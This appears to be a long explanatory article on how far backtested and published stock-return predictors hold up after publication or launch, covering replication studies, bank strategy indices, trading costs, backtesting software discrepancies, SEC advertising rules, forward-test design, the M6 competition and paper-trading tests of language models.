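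Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, reaches a similar result with simple arithmetic. Chen starts from a blind search through 29,000 strategies that trade on ratios of accounting figures. If all of them were worthless, about 1,450 (5%) would still have a t-statistic above 2 or below -2. Roughly 9,600 (33%) did, so luck can explain at most 15% of those. Chen assumes that researchers with some understanding of companies find real predictors at least as often as a blind search does, so at least 85% of published findings should be true.

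The 15% limit on false findings is too pessimistic because it is calculated as if every strategy in the search were worthless. A worthless strategy has a t-statistic between −0.5 and 0.5 about 38% of the time. If all 29,000 were worthless, about 11,000 would fall in that range, but only about 6,300 did. So at most 56% of the strategies can be worthless, which lowers the limit to about 9%. Other blind searches produced fewer high t-statistics, and using their figures raises the limit to 25%.

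A "true" predictor here is one whose average return in the original period was not zero. It may still have been much smaller than the study reported, and Chen does not examine whether it lasted. To estimate the exaggeration, Chen and Zimmermann use the variance, V, of the t-statistics of all the predictors that researchers tried:

share of the measured return to keep = 1 − 1/V

If all predictors were worthless, luck alone would give their t-statistics a variance, V, of about 1, and an investor should expect no return from them. Because the failed predictors are unpublished, Chen and Zimmermann estimate V from the spread of the published t-statistics above 2. Their estimate is about 10, so a published return of 0.50% a month should shrink to 0.45%. More elaborate models by three research teams, including Harvey, Liu and Zhu, imply that selection accounts for 10–15% of the original returns.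 Most studies find that returns fall by roughly 50% in later years, and by this estimate luck explains only about a quarter of that fall.

The threshold of 3 may still suit an investor who loses money on every false predictor and can accept missing some real ones. But the number of predictors that fail it does not show that most are false. Chen and Zimmermann's conclusion applies only to differences in return between stocks. Among 21 predictors of the whole market's return that had seemed to work in real time, only 10 even pointed in the same direction when other researchers repeated the tests.

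### How the definition of success changes the count

In another well-known criticism, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) tested 452 predictors. According to Zheng, 65% failed at the usual threshold of 1.96, and 82% failed at 2.78, which allows for multiple testing. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) used 153 predictors to trace how the success rate changes with the method.

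| Test on US stocks | Predictors that pass |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Jensen and colleagues' data and portfolios | 55.6% |
| Without predictors that the original studies had not found significant | 61.3% |
| Alpha relative to the market in place of the raw return | 82.4% |
| The same, with a standard correction for multiple testing | 75.6% |
| The same, with a joint model of all predictors | 82.4% |

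The largest single jump comes from measuring alpha, the return beyond what a strategy's exposure to the market explains. For example, a strategy that buys calm stocks and sells volatile ones short tends to lose when the market rises. Its raw return can be near zero even if it does better than its market exposure would predict. Hou, Xue and Zhang tested whether a strategy made money, while Jensen and colleagues tested whether it had alpha. Both tests are sensible, and much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from this difference.

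The joint model initially assumes that every alpha is zero and adjusts its estimates only as far as the evidence requires. If a predictor does well, similar predictors become more credible too. The model also predicts that a typical alpha will be smaller in later years, so some decline is not evidence that the original finding was false. The actual decline was somewhat larger than predicted, which Jensen and colleagues think could reflect either trading or data mining. Predictors with higher original alphas also tended to have higher alphas later, which would not happen if the original differences had been pure luck.

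These pass rates include the years in which the original researchers found the predictors, so 82.4% is not a success rate on new data. The study's fairest new evidence is its data on 93 countries, because researchers had found most predictors in US returns. The joint model had the same pass rate with all countries included. Kelly and Pedersen work for the investment firm AQR Capital Management, which may use similar strategies.

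The results for stocks may not hold for other markets. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) examines 108 predictors of corporate bond returns and finds that most have no significant alpha after correction for measurement errors and look-ahead bias. In one case, a return of 0.30% a month came entirely from removing extreme returns with hindsight.

### Mined ratios against published research

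Many researchers believe that a predictor with a good economic explanation is less likely to be the product of luck. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested this by comparing 199 published predictors with the results of a blind search. They combined 242 figures, nearly all from company accounts, into about 29,000 ratios, such as debt divided by sales or the change in inventories divided by last year's assets. For each published predictor, they kept every ratio with a t-statistic beyond 2 over the same years, usually about 6,000.

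They then compared the two groups' returns after the original data ended. The published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the mined ratios kept 51%. If both groups had originally earned 1% a month, research and peer review would have added 0.02 percentage points a month to later returns.

Using only data from 1963 to 1980, the search also identified growth in assets, new issues of shares and debt, and rising inventories as signs of low future returns. Researchers published most of these patterns in the 1990s and 2000s.

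Blind searching does not work on all data, however. Chen and colleagues also formed 3,160 strategies by sorting stocks by the letters in their tickers, much as Arnott and colleagues had done to show how easily a worthless strategy can look good. The strategies with a t-statistic beyond 2 had later returns of about zero. The threshold was the same one used for accounting ratios, but the letters contained none of the real patterns that were common in the accounting data.

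Judgement may therefore matter most in the choice of data. Companies report inventories and debt because managers and investors consider them important, so even a blind search through accounts benefits from human knowledge. The study shows that a more detailed explanation adds little once researchers have chosen such data. It covers research published up to 2016 and does not show that theory is useless for data with few real patterns.

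Predictors explained by risk should hold up particularly well in later years, because if a stock earns a high return for being risky, investors who read about it have no reason to compete that return away. Chen and colleagues read the original studies and found that 36 of the 199 explained their predictor by risk. The returns of these 36 predictors fell by 71% after the original data ended, compared with 42% for the others. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the 71% fall is far too large for that. Either many of the risk explanations were wrong, or the rewards for these risks shrank.

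### Smaller returns since 2005

Most of the mined ratios never appeared in a journal, yet their returns fell as much as those of the published predictors, which complicates the view that publication causes the decline. Investors may have unknowingly traded away these returns, because many of the ratios resemble published ones. But the patterns found in the 1963–1980 data earned about as much in 1981–2004 as before, then only about 40% of their original returns in 2005–2022. If the original returns had been due to luck, they would have disappeared in 1981, right after the sample ended.

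Chen and colleagues therefore estimated a general fall in returns after 2004 alongside the fall after each study's data ended. The general fall was about 60% of the original returns. For predictors without a risk explanation, the remaining fall after the original data ended was close to zero, with a standard error of 14.5 percentage points. McLean and Pontiff had found a clear effect of publication after allowing for general changes. The two effects are hard to tell apart because the average predictor in their study was published in 2000, so most of its later record falls in years when returns were low across predictors. Computerized trading and easier access to data may have reduced returns as much as any single publication did.

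Chen and Welch (2026) show in *What Useful Alphas?* that little of the return from published predictors remains for investors who trade larger companies. They examined about 200 predictors, first with all stocks and then with only the largest companies, which together make up 90% of the market's value. The table gives the median monthly return before trading costs.

| | All stocks | Larger companies only |
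|---|---|---|
| Up to 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Leaving out the smallest companies removes almost half of the original return, even with no change over time. Their shares are expensive to trade, and a large fund cannot buy many of them without moving the price. A historical test that includes these companies can therefore show profits that few investors could have earned, even if neither leaked data nor luck affected the result.

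Among larger companies since 2006, the t-statistics of the predictors have a variance of 1.09, barely more than luck alone would produce. The formula for shrinking returns therefore keeps only about 8% of each predictor's return. The best predictor, which compares companies' cash profits, earned 0.66% a month, but the formula reduces this to 0.06%. Chen and Welch note that shrinking returns towards the average of all the predictors, instead of towards zero, would give about 0.13%. Both figures are below trading costs, which they put at around 0.20% a month for a typical strategy of this kind, even with fairly low costs per trade.

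Chen and Welch conclude that the predictors were real but that investors' trading has since largely eliminated their returns. The table shows when returns fell but not why, so the second claim is harder to establish than the first. They tested each predictor separately. Combining many predictors earned 2.5% to 3.8% a month up to 2005, but earlier research they cite puts the later return at no more than 0.2% after costs. They leave open whether newer machine-learning methods or private data do better.

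The analyst's rule for 500 large companies uses two of the best-known ideas in this literature, momentum (the return over the past year) and value (profit relative to price). In Chen and Welch's data on larger companies since 2006, the average momentum predictor earned 0.01% a month and the average value predictor lost 0.02%. She fitted her weights to 20 years of data, five of them before 2006, so the weights may rely on returns that have since disappeared.

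### Warning signs before publication

In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) rebuilt 72 published strategies and dropped 12 with a Sharpe ratio below 0.3 in the original period. The Sharpe ratios of the rest fell by 43% on average after publication. The researchers then looked for features that were associated with a larger fall and that an investor could have measured at the time of publication.

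| Feature | Relation to the later fall |
|---|---|
| Year of publication | About 5 percentage points more for each later year |
| Number of calculation steps | More steps, larger fall |
| Dependence on a few stocks or observations | More dependence, larger fall |
| Size of the companies traded | Larger companies, larger fall |
| Original t-statistic | Only a weak relation |

The year of publication alone explained 30% of the differences between strategies. Later researchers may have searched harder for new results, or investors may have reacted to them faster. The sample period may also have contributed, because the US data end in 2014. A strategy published in 1990 therefore had about 15 years of later returns before the general decline, while one published in 2008 had none. The 5 points a year cannot continue for long, because after 20 years they would add up to the entire Sharpe ratio.

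Complexity and dependence on a few observations explained another 15% of the differences. Both are signs of overfitting, because a formula with many steps gives a researcher more ways to improve the historical result, and a few extreme returns are unlikely to recur. Features that make a strategy easy for other investors to copy, such as trading in large companies, added almost nothing once Falck and colleagues accounted for the other features. On this evidence, luck played a larger role than Chen and Zimmermann conclude. But the comparison concerns only why some strategies faded more than others. If trading reduced the returns of all strategies by a similar amount, it would explain little of the difference between them but could still account for most of the average decline.

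The weak result for the t-statistic surprised Falck and colleagues, because critics of the literature usually recommend a higher threshold. To measure how much a result depended on particular stocks or observations, they removed a random 10% of the stocks and recalculated the Sharpe ratio, repeating this 100 times. Separately, they removed the 0.1% of observations that had contributed most to the result. The analyst can easily do both with her returns for 2001–2020. If leaving out 50 of her 500 companies sometimes cuts the Sharpe ratio from 0.8 to 0.3, she should expect the rule to do considerably worse in 2027 than it did in her tests.

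## How backtested trading strategies performed after launch

Academic predictors lost much of their return in the years after publication, but few investors trade them exactly as published. Banks and software users turn similar ideas into complete strategies with fixed rules and a known start date, so researchers can compare each strategy's backtest with its performance after launch.

Three studies have done this on a large scale. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez examined strategies that investment banks sell to institutions, a study summarized in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016). Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, used algorithms from Quantopian, an online platform where users wrote and tested trading strategies. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, returned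 to products for institutions with a much larger sample. (This is Chang Liu, who works for an asset manager, not the Liu who tested AI agents on artificial returns.)

| | Suhonen and colleagues | Wiecki and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 215 from 15 banks | 888 | 1,726 from ten institutions |
| Average backtest | 10.7 years | Not given | 13.7 years |
| Later record | 4.6 years on average | At least six months | 5.6 years on average |
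| Source of the later record | Index published by the bank | Simulation on later prices | Product's reported returns, before trading costs |

Each of these records is an index that a bank calculates from a formula, not the returns of an investor's account, so it can rise even if no client has put money into the strategy. But the bank typically cannot change the rules after the launch date, so the index's performance after that date is a forward test of those rules.

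### Bank strategies before and after launch

The median Sharpe ratio of the bank strategies was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 after launch. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* found that only 18 of the 215 strategies did at least as well after launch as in their backtests, and 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73%, more than the 50% investors commonly allow for.

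The financial crisis of 2008–2009 could have caused some of this fall. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) also compares the last three years of each backtest with the first three years after launch, and the median fall was still 62%. The article presents this comparison as a way to avoid the crisis, but a strategy launched in 2007 still had the crisis in its first three years. The launch dates are better evidence against the crisis explanation. More than half of the strategies went live in 2010 or later, so the crisis could only have hurt their backtests.

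The most complex strategies, those with many rules, filters and settings, lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest did, as one would expect from the mathematics of selection.

After launch, some strategies also lost their intended exposures. Strategies described as buying cheap companies moved with the value factor in backtests but not after launch, according to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018), a summary of the published version. Strategies based on stock market volatility or on differences between countries' interest rates kept their intended exposures much better.

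The sample leaves out strategies that banks had already withdrawn. Lennkh's firm, Clear Alpha, later collected data on these, and the trade news site Risk.net reported in *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* that they lost 90% of their Sharpe ratio after launch. With versions of the same strategy counted once, there were about 110 withdrawn strategies and 300 live ones, so including both groups would raise the typical loss from 73% to roughly 78%. Banks also withdrew products because few clients bought them or tighter rules made indices more expensive to run, so a withdrawal does not always mean a strategy failed.

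A follow-up by Suhonen and Lennkh in 2019 included both live and discontinued strategies. LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, reports that leaving out the discontinued ones overstates returns by 7–14% for portfolios with several types of asset and by up to 37% for portfolios of stock strategies. The most complex strategies were discontinued at twice the rate of simpler ones. From 2008 to 2017, a portfolio of all the stock strategies had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.21.

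### What 888 Quantopian backtests predicted

Wiecki and colleagues tested whether the algorithms with the best backtests also did best later, using the backtesting program Zipline to run each algorithm on prices from after its development. Quantpedia's *Quantopian's Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms* reproduces their main conclusions. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation of at most 0.16.

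This weak result is partly due to the short later records. Suppose the algorithms' true yearly Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. An estimate from six months of returns has a typical error of about 1.4, so even knowing every true ratio would explain only 11% of the variation in these estimates. A five-year backtest of a rule chosen in advance would explain about 6%. The actual figure is even lower, but it does not prove that backtests contain no information.

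Wiecki and colleagues found that the more backtests a user had run, the further the algorithm's later Sharpe ratio fell below its backtested one. This is unusually direct evidence that repeated testing inflates backtest results. But users may have run more tests on complicated strategies, which could have done worse for other reasons.

A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtests, such as volatility and the frequency of extreme returns, did better. It explained 17% of the variation among algorithms left out of its training data. But most of those algorithms traded in the same later months as the ones used for training, and Wiecki and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply reflect which type of strategy did well in that period.

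The sample probably includes few strategies that users dropped early because of poor backtests. Their absence narrows the range of backtest Sharpe ratios, which makes any link with later results harder to see. Adding them might make backtests look somewhat more useful, at least for identifying bad strategies.

### Launching after a good period

A strategy's return can fall after launch even if its backtest was accurate. Suppose cheap companies usually beat expensive ones by 2% a year, but last year they beat them by 8%. A bank launches a value strategy whose backtest shows a 9% return for last year, one point more than the value style as a whole. If the style's return goes back to 2% and the strategy keeps its one-point lead, it earns 3% in its first year, two thirds less than in the backtest.

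Liu looked for this pattern by comparing each strategy's return in the year before launch with its return in the year after. He rescaled all returns to a volatility of 10%, so a return of 4% corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. The average return fell from 4.1% before launch to 1.0% after, and for stock strategies it fell from 4.1% to 1.1%.

He then sorted the strategies into five groups by how well each strategy's style had done before launch compared with its long-run average. The average return after launch rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the group whose styles had been weakest and fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two groups whose styles had been strongest.

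These averages are imprecise, and Liu's other tests support the explanation less well than he concludes. One regression measures the change in return relative to similar strategies. Liu reads its positive coefficient as a sign that strong styles led to larger falls, but by his own definition of the change, it means smaller falls. He also found that a strategy's recent return was no higher at launch than in other months of the preceding three years. Banks therefore did not pick the peak month for each strategy, though they could still have launched during a good period that lasted several years.

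Comparing a strategy with others of the same style should remove the effect of a period when that style did well. Liu subtracted the average return of the other strategies in the same group, such as momentum or value. Before this adjustment, each extra percentage point of return in the backtest's last year was associated with an extra 0.137 points in the first year after launch. The adjustment reduced this to 0.034 points, a drop of 75%.

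This drop exaggerates the loss of predictive value. Liu's formulas rescale the original returns to 10% volatility but not the returns relative to similar strategies, which vary only about half as much. The drop is closer to 50% after allowing for that difference. Both calculations also compare strategies of the same style launched in the same year, so the first calculation had already removed much of the effect of a good period. It is safer to conclude that the backtest predicted little before the adjustment and even less after it.

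Liu's formula for investors estimates a strategy's expected return as 0.137 times its backtest return, minus 5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which the style's recent return exceeds its long-run average. A strategy with a 12% backtest return, launched when its style was 1.5 standard deviations above average, would have an expected return of about −6%. But the return changes in Liu's two extreme groups differ by about 5 points, and the strongest and weakest fifths of a normal distribution are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, which suggests a deduction nearer 2 points per standard deviation. The long-run average also includes years after the launch, which an investor could not have known at the time.

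Liu also tried to predict which strategies would fail, training a model on earlier launches and testing it on later ones. For strategies designed mainly to earn high returns, the model did about as well as guessing at predicting which would lose money in their first year, giving a losing strategy a higher risk score than a profitable one 48% of the time. It was much better at predicting which strategies' returns would fall furthest, but that is easier because a strategy with a very high backtest return has further to fall.

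The data exclude strategies that the institutions never launched. Liu thinks including them would make the average fall larger. A smaller fall seems more likely if institutions rejected strategies mainly for poor backtests, because those strategies' returns had less room to fall. The sample also excludes strategies with less than six months of returns after launch. Liu's figures don't subtract trading costs and fees, so investors would have earned less than the reported 1.0%.

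### From a correct forecast to a profit

Several costs come between a correct forecast and the investor's return:

- The spread is the gap between the price at which an investor can buy a share and the lower price at which she can sell it.
- Delay lets the price move between the forecast and the trade.
- Price impact is the change in price that the investor's own order causes.
- Fees pay the broker, the fund manager or the bank.

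Suppose the analyst develops a daily version of her rule, and the shares it picks beat the market by an average of 5 basis points (0.05%) the next day, which adds up to about 12.6% a year. She buys new shares every morning and sells them the next morning. A typical share costs $50.01 to buy and sells for $49.99, so she loses 2 cents, or 4 basis points, to the spread.

| | Basis points per day |
|---|---|
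| Return above the market, measured from the previous close | +5.0 |
| Lost by trading at the next opening price | −1.0 |
| Spread | −4.0 |
| Price impact, 1 point when buying and 1 when selling | −2.0 |
| Management fee of 1% a year | −0.4 |
| Left for the investor | −2.4 |

The strategy now trails the market by about 6% a year, although the forecasts are as accurate as before. It might beat the market if she traded less often. Suppose she holds each share for five days and it beats the market by an average of 3 basis points a day, or 15 in total. Delay, spread and price impact still cost 7 basis points, but she pays them only once in five days. The fee costs another 2. That leaves 6 basis points every five days, or about 3% a year.

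The profit also depends on how much money she invests. A common rule of thumb is that price impact grows with the square root of the order size. Her five-day strategy breaks even when the impact reaches 4 points on each side, four times the original figure, which by this rule happens when her orders are 16 times as large. This limit is the strategy's capacity, and a backtest that assumes the same cost for every order size cannot measure it.

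Fees can matter just as much to an investor in a bank strategy. LeCompte reports that the indices excluded fees, which were 0.75% to 1% a year in the early years of the follow-up study and 0% to 0.5% in its last few years. Before those fees, a portfolio of all the strategies earned an average of only 0.80% a year above the risk-free rate. Fees at the early rates would have taken almost all of that.

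### The same strategy in different programs

Researchers who agree on the trading costs can still get different results, because backtesting programs apply the costs differently. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* ran 15 strategies through five programs, using the same prices for 180 large US companies from 2020 to 2024. For the one strategy with no trading costs, all five programs gave the same return.

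| Type of strategy, with costs | Largest difference in five-year return between two programs |
|---|---|
| Simple, such as holding equal amounts of each share | 0.18% |
| Based on past price trends | 0.28–0.30% |
| Based on machine learning | 0.41–0.49% |
| Replacing the whole portfolio every month | 3.6–3.7% |

The 0.18% difference arose because two programs recorded the starting value of the portfolio before paying for the first purchases, and three recorded it afterwards. The larger differences came from costs on later trades, so they mainly affected the strategies that traded most. No strategy had a positive Sharpe ratio in one program and a negative one in another.

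For a $1 billion portfolio, the largest difference is worth closer to $7 million a year. The researchers put it at $37 million a year, but that amount built up over five years.

Backtrader, one of the five programs, needed correcting before the comparison. By default, it divides the commission rate by 100, so a user who enters 0.0018, meaning 18 basis points, is charged only 0.18 basis points. The study uses 18 basis points per trade as a typical cost for a retail investor. At that rate, the analyst's daily strategy would pay 36 basis points a day in commission to earn 5 before costs. With the default setting, the commission would be only 0.36 basis points a day, and the backtest would show a profit of almost 12% a year, with nothing in the chart to suggest a mistake.

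The researchers excluded another program, NautilusTrader, partly because it stopped without an error message after 62 of the 1,258 trading days. Running a strategy in a second program can expose such faults, but it can't correct an unrealistic cost assumption, because both programs would use the same one.

### US rules on advertised backtests

US investment advisers may advertise backtests only under extra conditions. The SEC adopted its current marketing rule in December 2020 and required advisers to comply from November 2022. As adopted, the rule requires an adviser who shows hypothetical performance, such as a backtest, to have policies to ensure that it is relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals. The adviser must also give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions behind the results and the risks of relying on them.

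When it adopted the rule, the SEC said that advisers generally would not be able to meet these conditions in advertisements to a mass audience. An adviser can more easily justify sending a backtest to a pension fund with staff to analyse it than posting it on a public website.

If an advertisement shows returns before fees, it must show returns after fees at least as prominently. This applies to backtests too, and the adviser may use an assumed fee. The rule does not specify a correction for the number of strategies the adviser tried.

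The rule covers investment advisers, so a bank that sells a strategy index without acting as an adviser may face different requirements. Simulated results for futures and other commodity investments must carry the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's printed warning.

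## Recording forecasts before the outcome is known

The forward tests of bank strategies were a by-product of selling the strategies. A researcher who plans a forward test can also decide beforehand what will count as success and commit to reporting failures.

### Setting up a forward test

The analyst with the monthly rule could proceed as follows:

1. In December 2026 she saves a dated copy of everything that produces a forecast, including the weights, the program, the data sources and the exact version of the language model. If she intends to refit the weights every year, she writes down how.
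2. She fixes one main score, a benchmark and an end date. For example, she will compare the squared errors of her forecasts with those of each share's past average return until December 2029.
3. At the end of each month, before the market reopens, she stores the 500 forecasts where she cannot alter them.
4. She publishes a list of every rule she is testing, and later reports the results of all of them, including any that she stopped.
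5. On the end date, she scores the rule and the benchmark on the same shares and months.

She can complete the third step without revealing her forecasts immediately. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. If she changes one forecast from 1.5% to 1.6%, the code changes completely, and with a modern function nobody knows how to make a second file with the same code. She can publish the code in January and the file in February, and anyone can then check that they match. But the code proves only that the file existed in January. She could publish codes for 20 files and later reveal only the one that did best, so she has to announce beforehand how many codes she will publish.

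Without a fixed end date, a forecaster can stop after a lucky stretch. Even over decades, measured performance depends on the start and end dates. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, give the example of Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, which gained about 10 percentage points a year more than the S&P 500 from 1965 to 2022. That lead came from the years up to 2002. From 2003 to 2022, their yearly gains did not differ significantly.

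### How a recorded forecast can still mislead

Suppose an analyst starts recording forecasts from 16 worthless rules in January 2027 and, after each quarter, quietly drops the ones that trailed the market. On average, eight remain in April, four in July, two in October and one at the end of the year. The remaining rule has beaten the market four quarters in a row, and its forecasts have genuine timestamps. Readers can discount this record only if they know about the other 15 rules.

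Even when every result is published, the best one still partly reflects luck. For 20 worthless strategies, the formula for the expected best result gives an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 after one year and about 4.3 after 50 trading days, because luck has a larger effect on a shorter test. A forward test therefore needs the same correction for the number of entries as a backtest, though its organizer can at least count them.

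A model can also change while its name stays the same. If the provider replaces the analyst's language model in March 2027, her results before and after that month come from two different forecasting rules. She can avoid this by using a model whose parameters she can download and keep. Otherwise, she should treat the new version as a new entry.

A timestamp also does not prove that anyone could have traded on the forecast. Many live tests use paper trading, which simulates orders at current market prices, and these simulated orders can be as unrealistic as those in a backtest.

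### The M6 competition

The M6 competition offered $300,000 in prizes for forecasting 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds over 12 four-week rounds, from March 2022 to February 2023. Teams submitted six numbers for every asset by 6 p.m. GMT on the Sunday before each round. Five were the probabilities that the asset's return would be in the lowest fifth of the 100 returns, the next fifth, and so on up to the highest. The sixth was the asset's weight in the team's simulated portfolio, with a negative weight for a bet that its price would fall.

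The organizers scored the probabilities for each asset with the ranked probability score:

RPS = ⅕ Σ (Qⱼ − Fⱼ)²

Fⱼ is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in fifth j or a lower one, and Qⱼ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all five fifths, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%. The table compares this benchmark with a confident forecast.

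| Probabilities, from lowest fifth to highest | Score if the asset finishes in the highest fifth | Score if it finishes in the lowest | Average if all fifths are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 60% | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

A team that was confident without reason therefore did worse than one that admitted it knew nothing. Of the 163 teams that took part from the first round, 25 submitted the benchmark's probabilities.

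| Result over the whole competition | Teams, out of 163 |
|---|---|
| More accurate forecasts than the benchmark | 38 |
| Better portfolio score than equal amounts of all 100 assets | 47 |
| Both | 11 |
| More accurate forecasts in every one of the 12 rounds | 3 |
| Better portfolio score in every round | 0 |

Luck is unlikely to explain why three teams beat the forecast benchmark in all 12 rounds. If each round had been a coin toss, a given team would have had a one in 4,096 chance of doing so. But a team could beat this benchmark without knowing which assets would rise. A bond fund usually moves less than a share, so its return tends to land in the middle of the ranking. If its true probabilities of landing in each fifth of the ranking are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, a team that knows them scores 0.120 on average, while the benchmark scores 0.128 (lower is better). These probabilities don't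 help the team decide whether to buy the fund, because it is as likely to rank high as low.

This may be one reason why Makridakis and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 between forecast accuracy and portfolio performance. Among the 11 teams that beat both benchmarks, none improved on the forecast benchmark by more than 2.2%.

The published portfolio scores match the whole year's return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns, which makes them look more impressive than they are. Sixteen of the 148 teams with portfolios of their own scored above 6.4, which would be extraordinary for a yearly Sharpe ratio. Dividing by the square root of 240, the number of trading days, turns 6.4 into an ordinary yearly ratio of about 0.41. A strategy with a true ratio of zero exceeds that in roughly a third of years. The average team lost 3.1%, while the benchmark gained 0.5%. The organizers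 write that separating skill from luck would take a much longer competition.

M6 handled dropouts by carrying a team's last submission forward. This kept teams in the results after a bad start, but it also left many old forecasts in use. Only 26 of the 163 teams made a new submission in all 12 rounds, and 39 never updated their first one. In the final round, 42.5% of the submissions in use were more than six months old. The low success rates therefore partly reflect forecasts that teams had stopped updating. Active teams could also change their methods, so the contest was a fair test of teams but not of individual models. The winner of the portfolio contest, for example, changed its strategy eight times by the organizers' measure.

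The trades were also slightly unrealistic. The published formula calculated the first day's return from Friday's close, but teams could submit until Sunday evening, so they could earn a simulated profit from weekend news that no investor could have traded on at Friday's price. The formula also excluded trading costs.

The average of all the forecasts, excluding copies of the benchmark, was more accurate than the benchmark, and calculating it required no hindsight about which teams were good. The average portfolio, however, beat its benchmark only after the organizers removed roughly the worst fifth of the teams, and nobody could have identified those teams in advance.

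### Language models with paper portfolios

Most live tests of language models are much shorter than M6. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models current prices and news for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model divided one simulated portfolio among 15 large US shares and cash, and another among bets on ten questions at Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on events such as a recession. The formula for a portfolio's value leaves out trading costs.

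All 21 models made money on shares, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. The results table does not include returns for an index fund or for equal amounts of the 15 shares, so readers cannot tell whether any model beat these passive investments. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 models lost money, including GPT-4.1, which lost 34% despite having the highest return on shares.

The models' annualized Sharpe ratios on shares ranged from 0.60 to 2.64. Over 50 days, the standard error of one such ratio is about 2.2, which is more than the whole range. Comparisons between models are more precise than that, because the models chose from the same shares on the same days. But if any two portfolios had a correlation of 0.9, luck alone would give the 21 ratios a standard deviation of about 0.7. The actual figure was 0.63, so the ranking could be entirely due to luck.

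This also weakens two of the study's conclusions. The Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated, and Yu and colleagues infer that success in one market does not carry over to the other. They also found almost no relation between returns on shares and the models' scores on LMArena, a ranking of general chat ability. With so much noise, both correlations would probably be weak even if some models were better traders.

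Yu and colleagues checked whether the models were guessing at random by recalculating the returns with each portfolio several days out of date. Using older decisions worsened the results on Polymarket. On shares, a two-day delay raised the return by only about 0.03 percentage points, so the test gives little evidence that the models timed their share purchases well.

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested four designs of trading agent in Agent Market Arena, each with five language models. From 1 August to 30 September 2025, every agent chose daily whether to buy, sell or hold in simulated trading of Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether. The best agent on Tesla had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, compared with 6.00 for holding the share, but it earned 40.8%, less than the 46.9% from holding.

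Qian and colleagues' own table contradicts their conclusion that agents can consistently beat buying and holding. None of the 20 combinations of design and model beat holding Tesla, and only two beat holding Bitcoin. Five beat holding Ether, but all five used the same design and had the same reported return of 39.66%. That design also had identical results with all five models on the other assets, so its five versions must have made practically the same trades and amount to one entry.

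HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports a similar contest among ten models, which began in April 2026. Each model started with a simulated $100,000 and could trade currencies, precious metals and the S&P index with borrowed money. After six weeks, the results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek. Borrowing enlarges gains and losses, so a wide range does not by itself show that the models differ in ability. HKU Business School calls the results only a snapshot and plans to continue the test.

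### Thousands of accounts, some with real money

A few tests have used real money. Alpha Arena, a contest organized by nof1, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) call it the best-known example and report a much larger test of their own in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work for DX Research Group, which develops trading agents.

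From 26 February to 18 March 2026, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts. One language model traded 12 highly speculative tokens for all the accounts, following each owner's settings. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account kept about 49% of its value. Each trade carried a 2.3% fee, so buying and then selling a token cost 4.6%. The orders were real, but losses under such fees are weak evidence of whether a language model can forecast share returns.

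Counting each account as a separate forecast also overstates the amount of evidence. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. If its price then fell, they all lost money, which is closer to one failed forecast than to 1,544.

From June to August 2026, the same group followed a second fleet of agents that traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a price without an expiry date. Most of the agents had simulated accounts of $10,000. The fleet lost $217,000 in less than two months, adjusted for changing fees. Over four days in August, 41% of its completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The results would probably have been worse with more realistic prices, because the simulation filled every order at the current price and did not account for the order's effect on that price.

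Barton and colleagues also measured how much results varied between agents that did not differ meaningfully. Agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart. Of two set-ups that were identical except for a 15-minute difference in their schedules, one made $21 and the other lost $88. The agents that did best in one period did no better than the others in the next.

A test with shares confirms that many entries can easily end up making the same few bets. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents simulated accounts of $100,000 each. The agents came from four model families, and some could read messages from one another. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the accounts together gained 0.62%, while an S&P 500 fund gained 1.86%. Only 35 of the 200 agents beat the fund.

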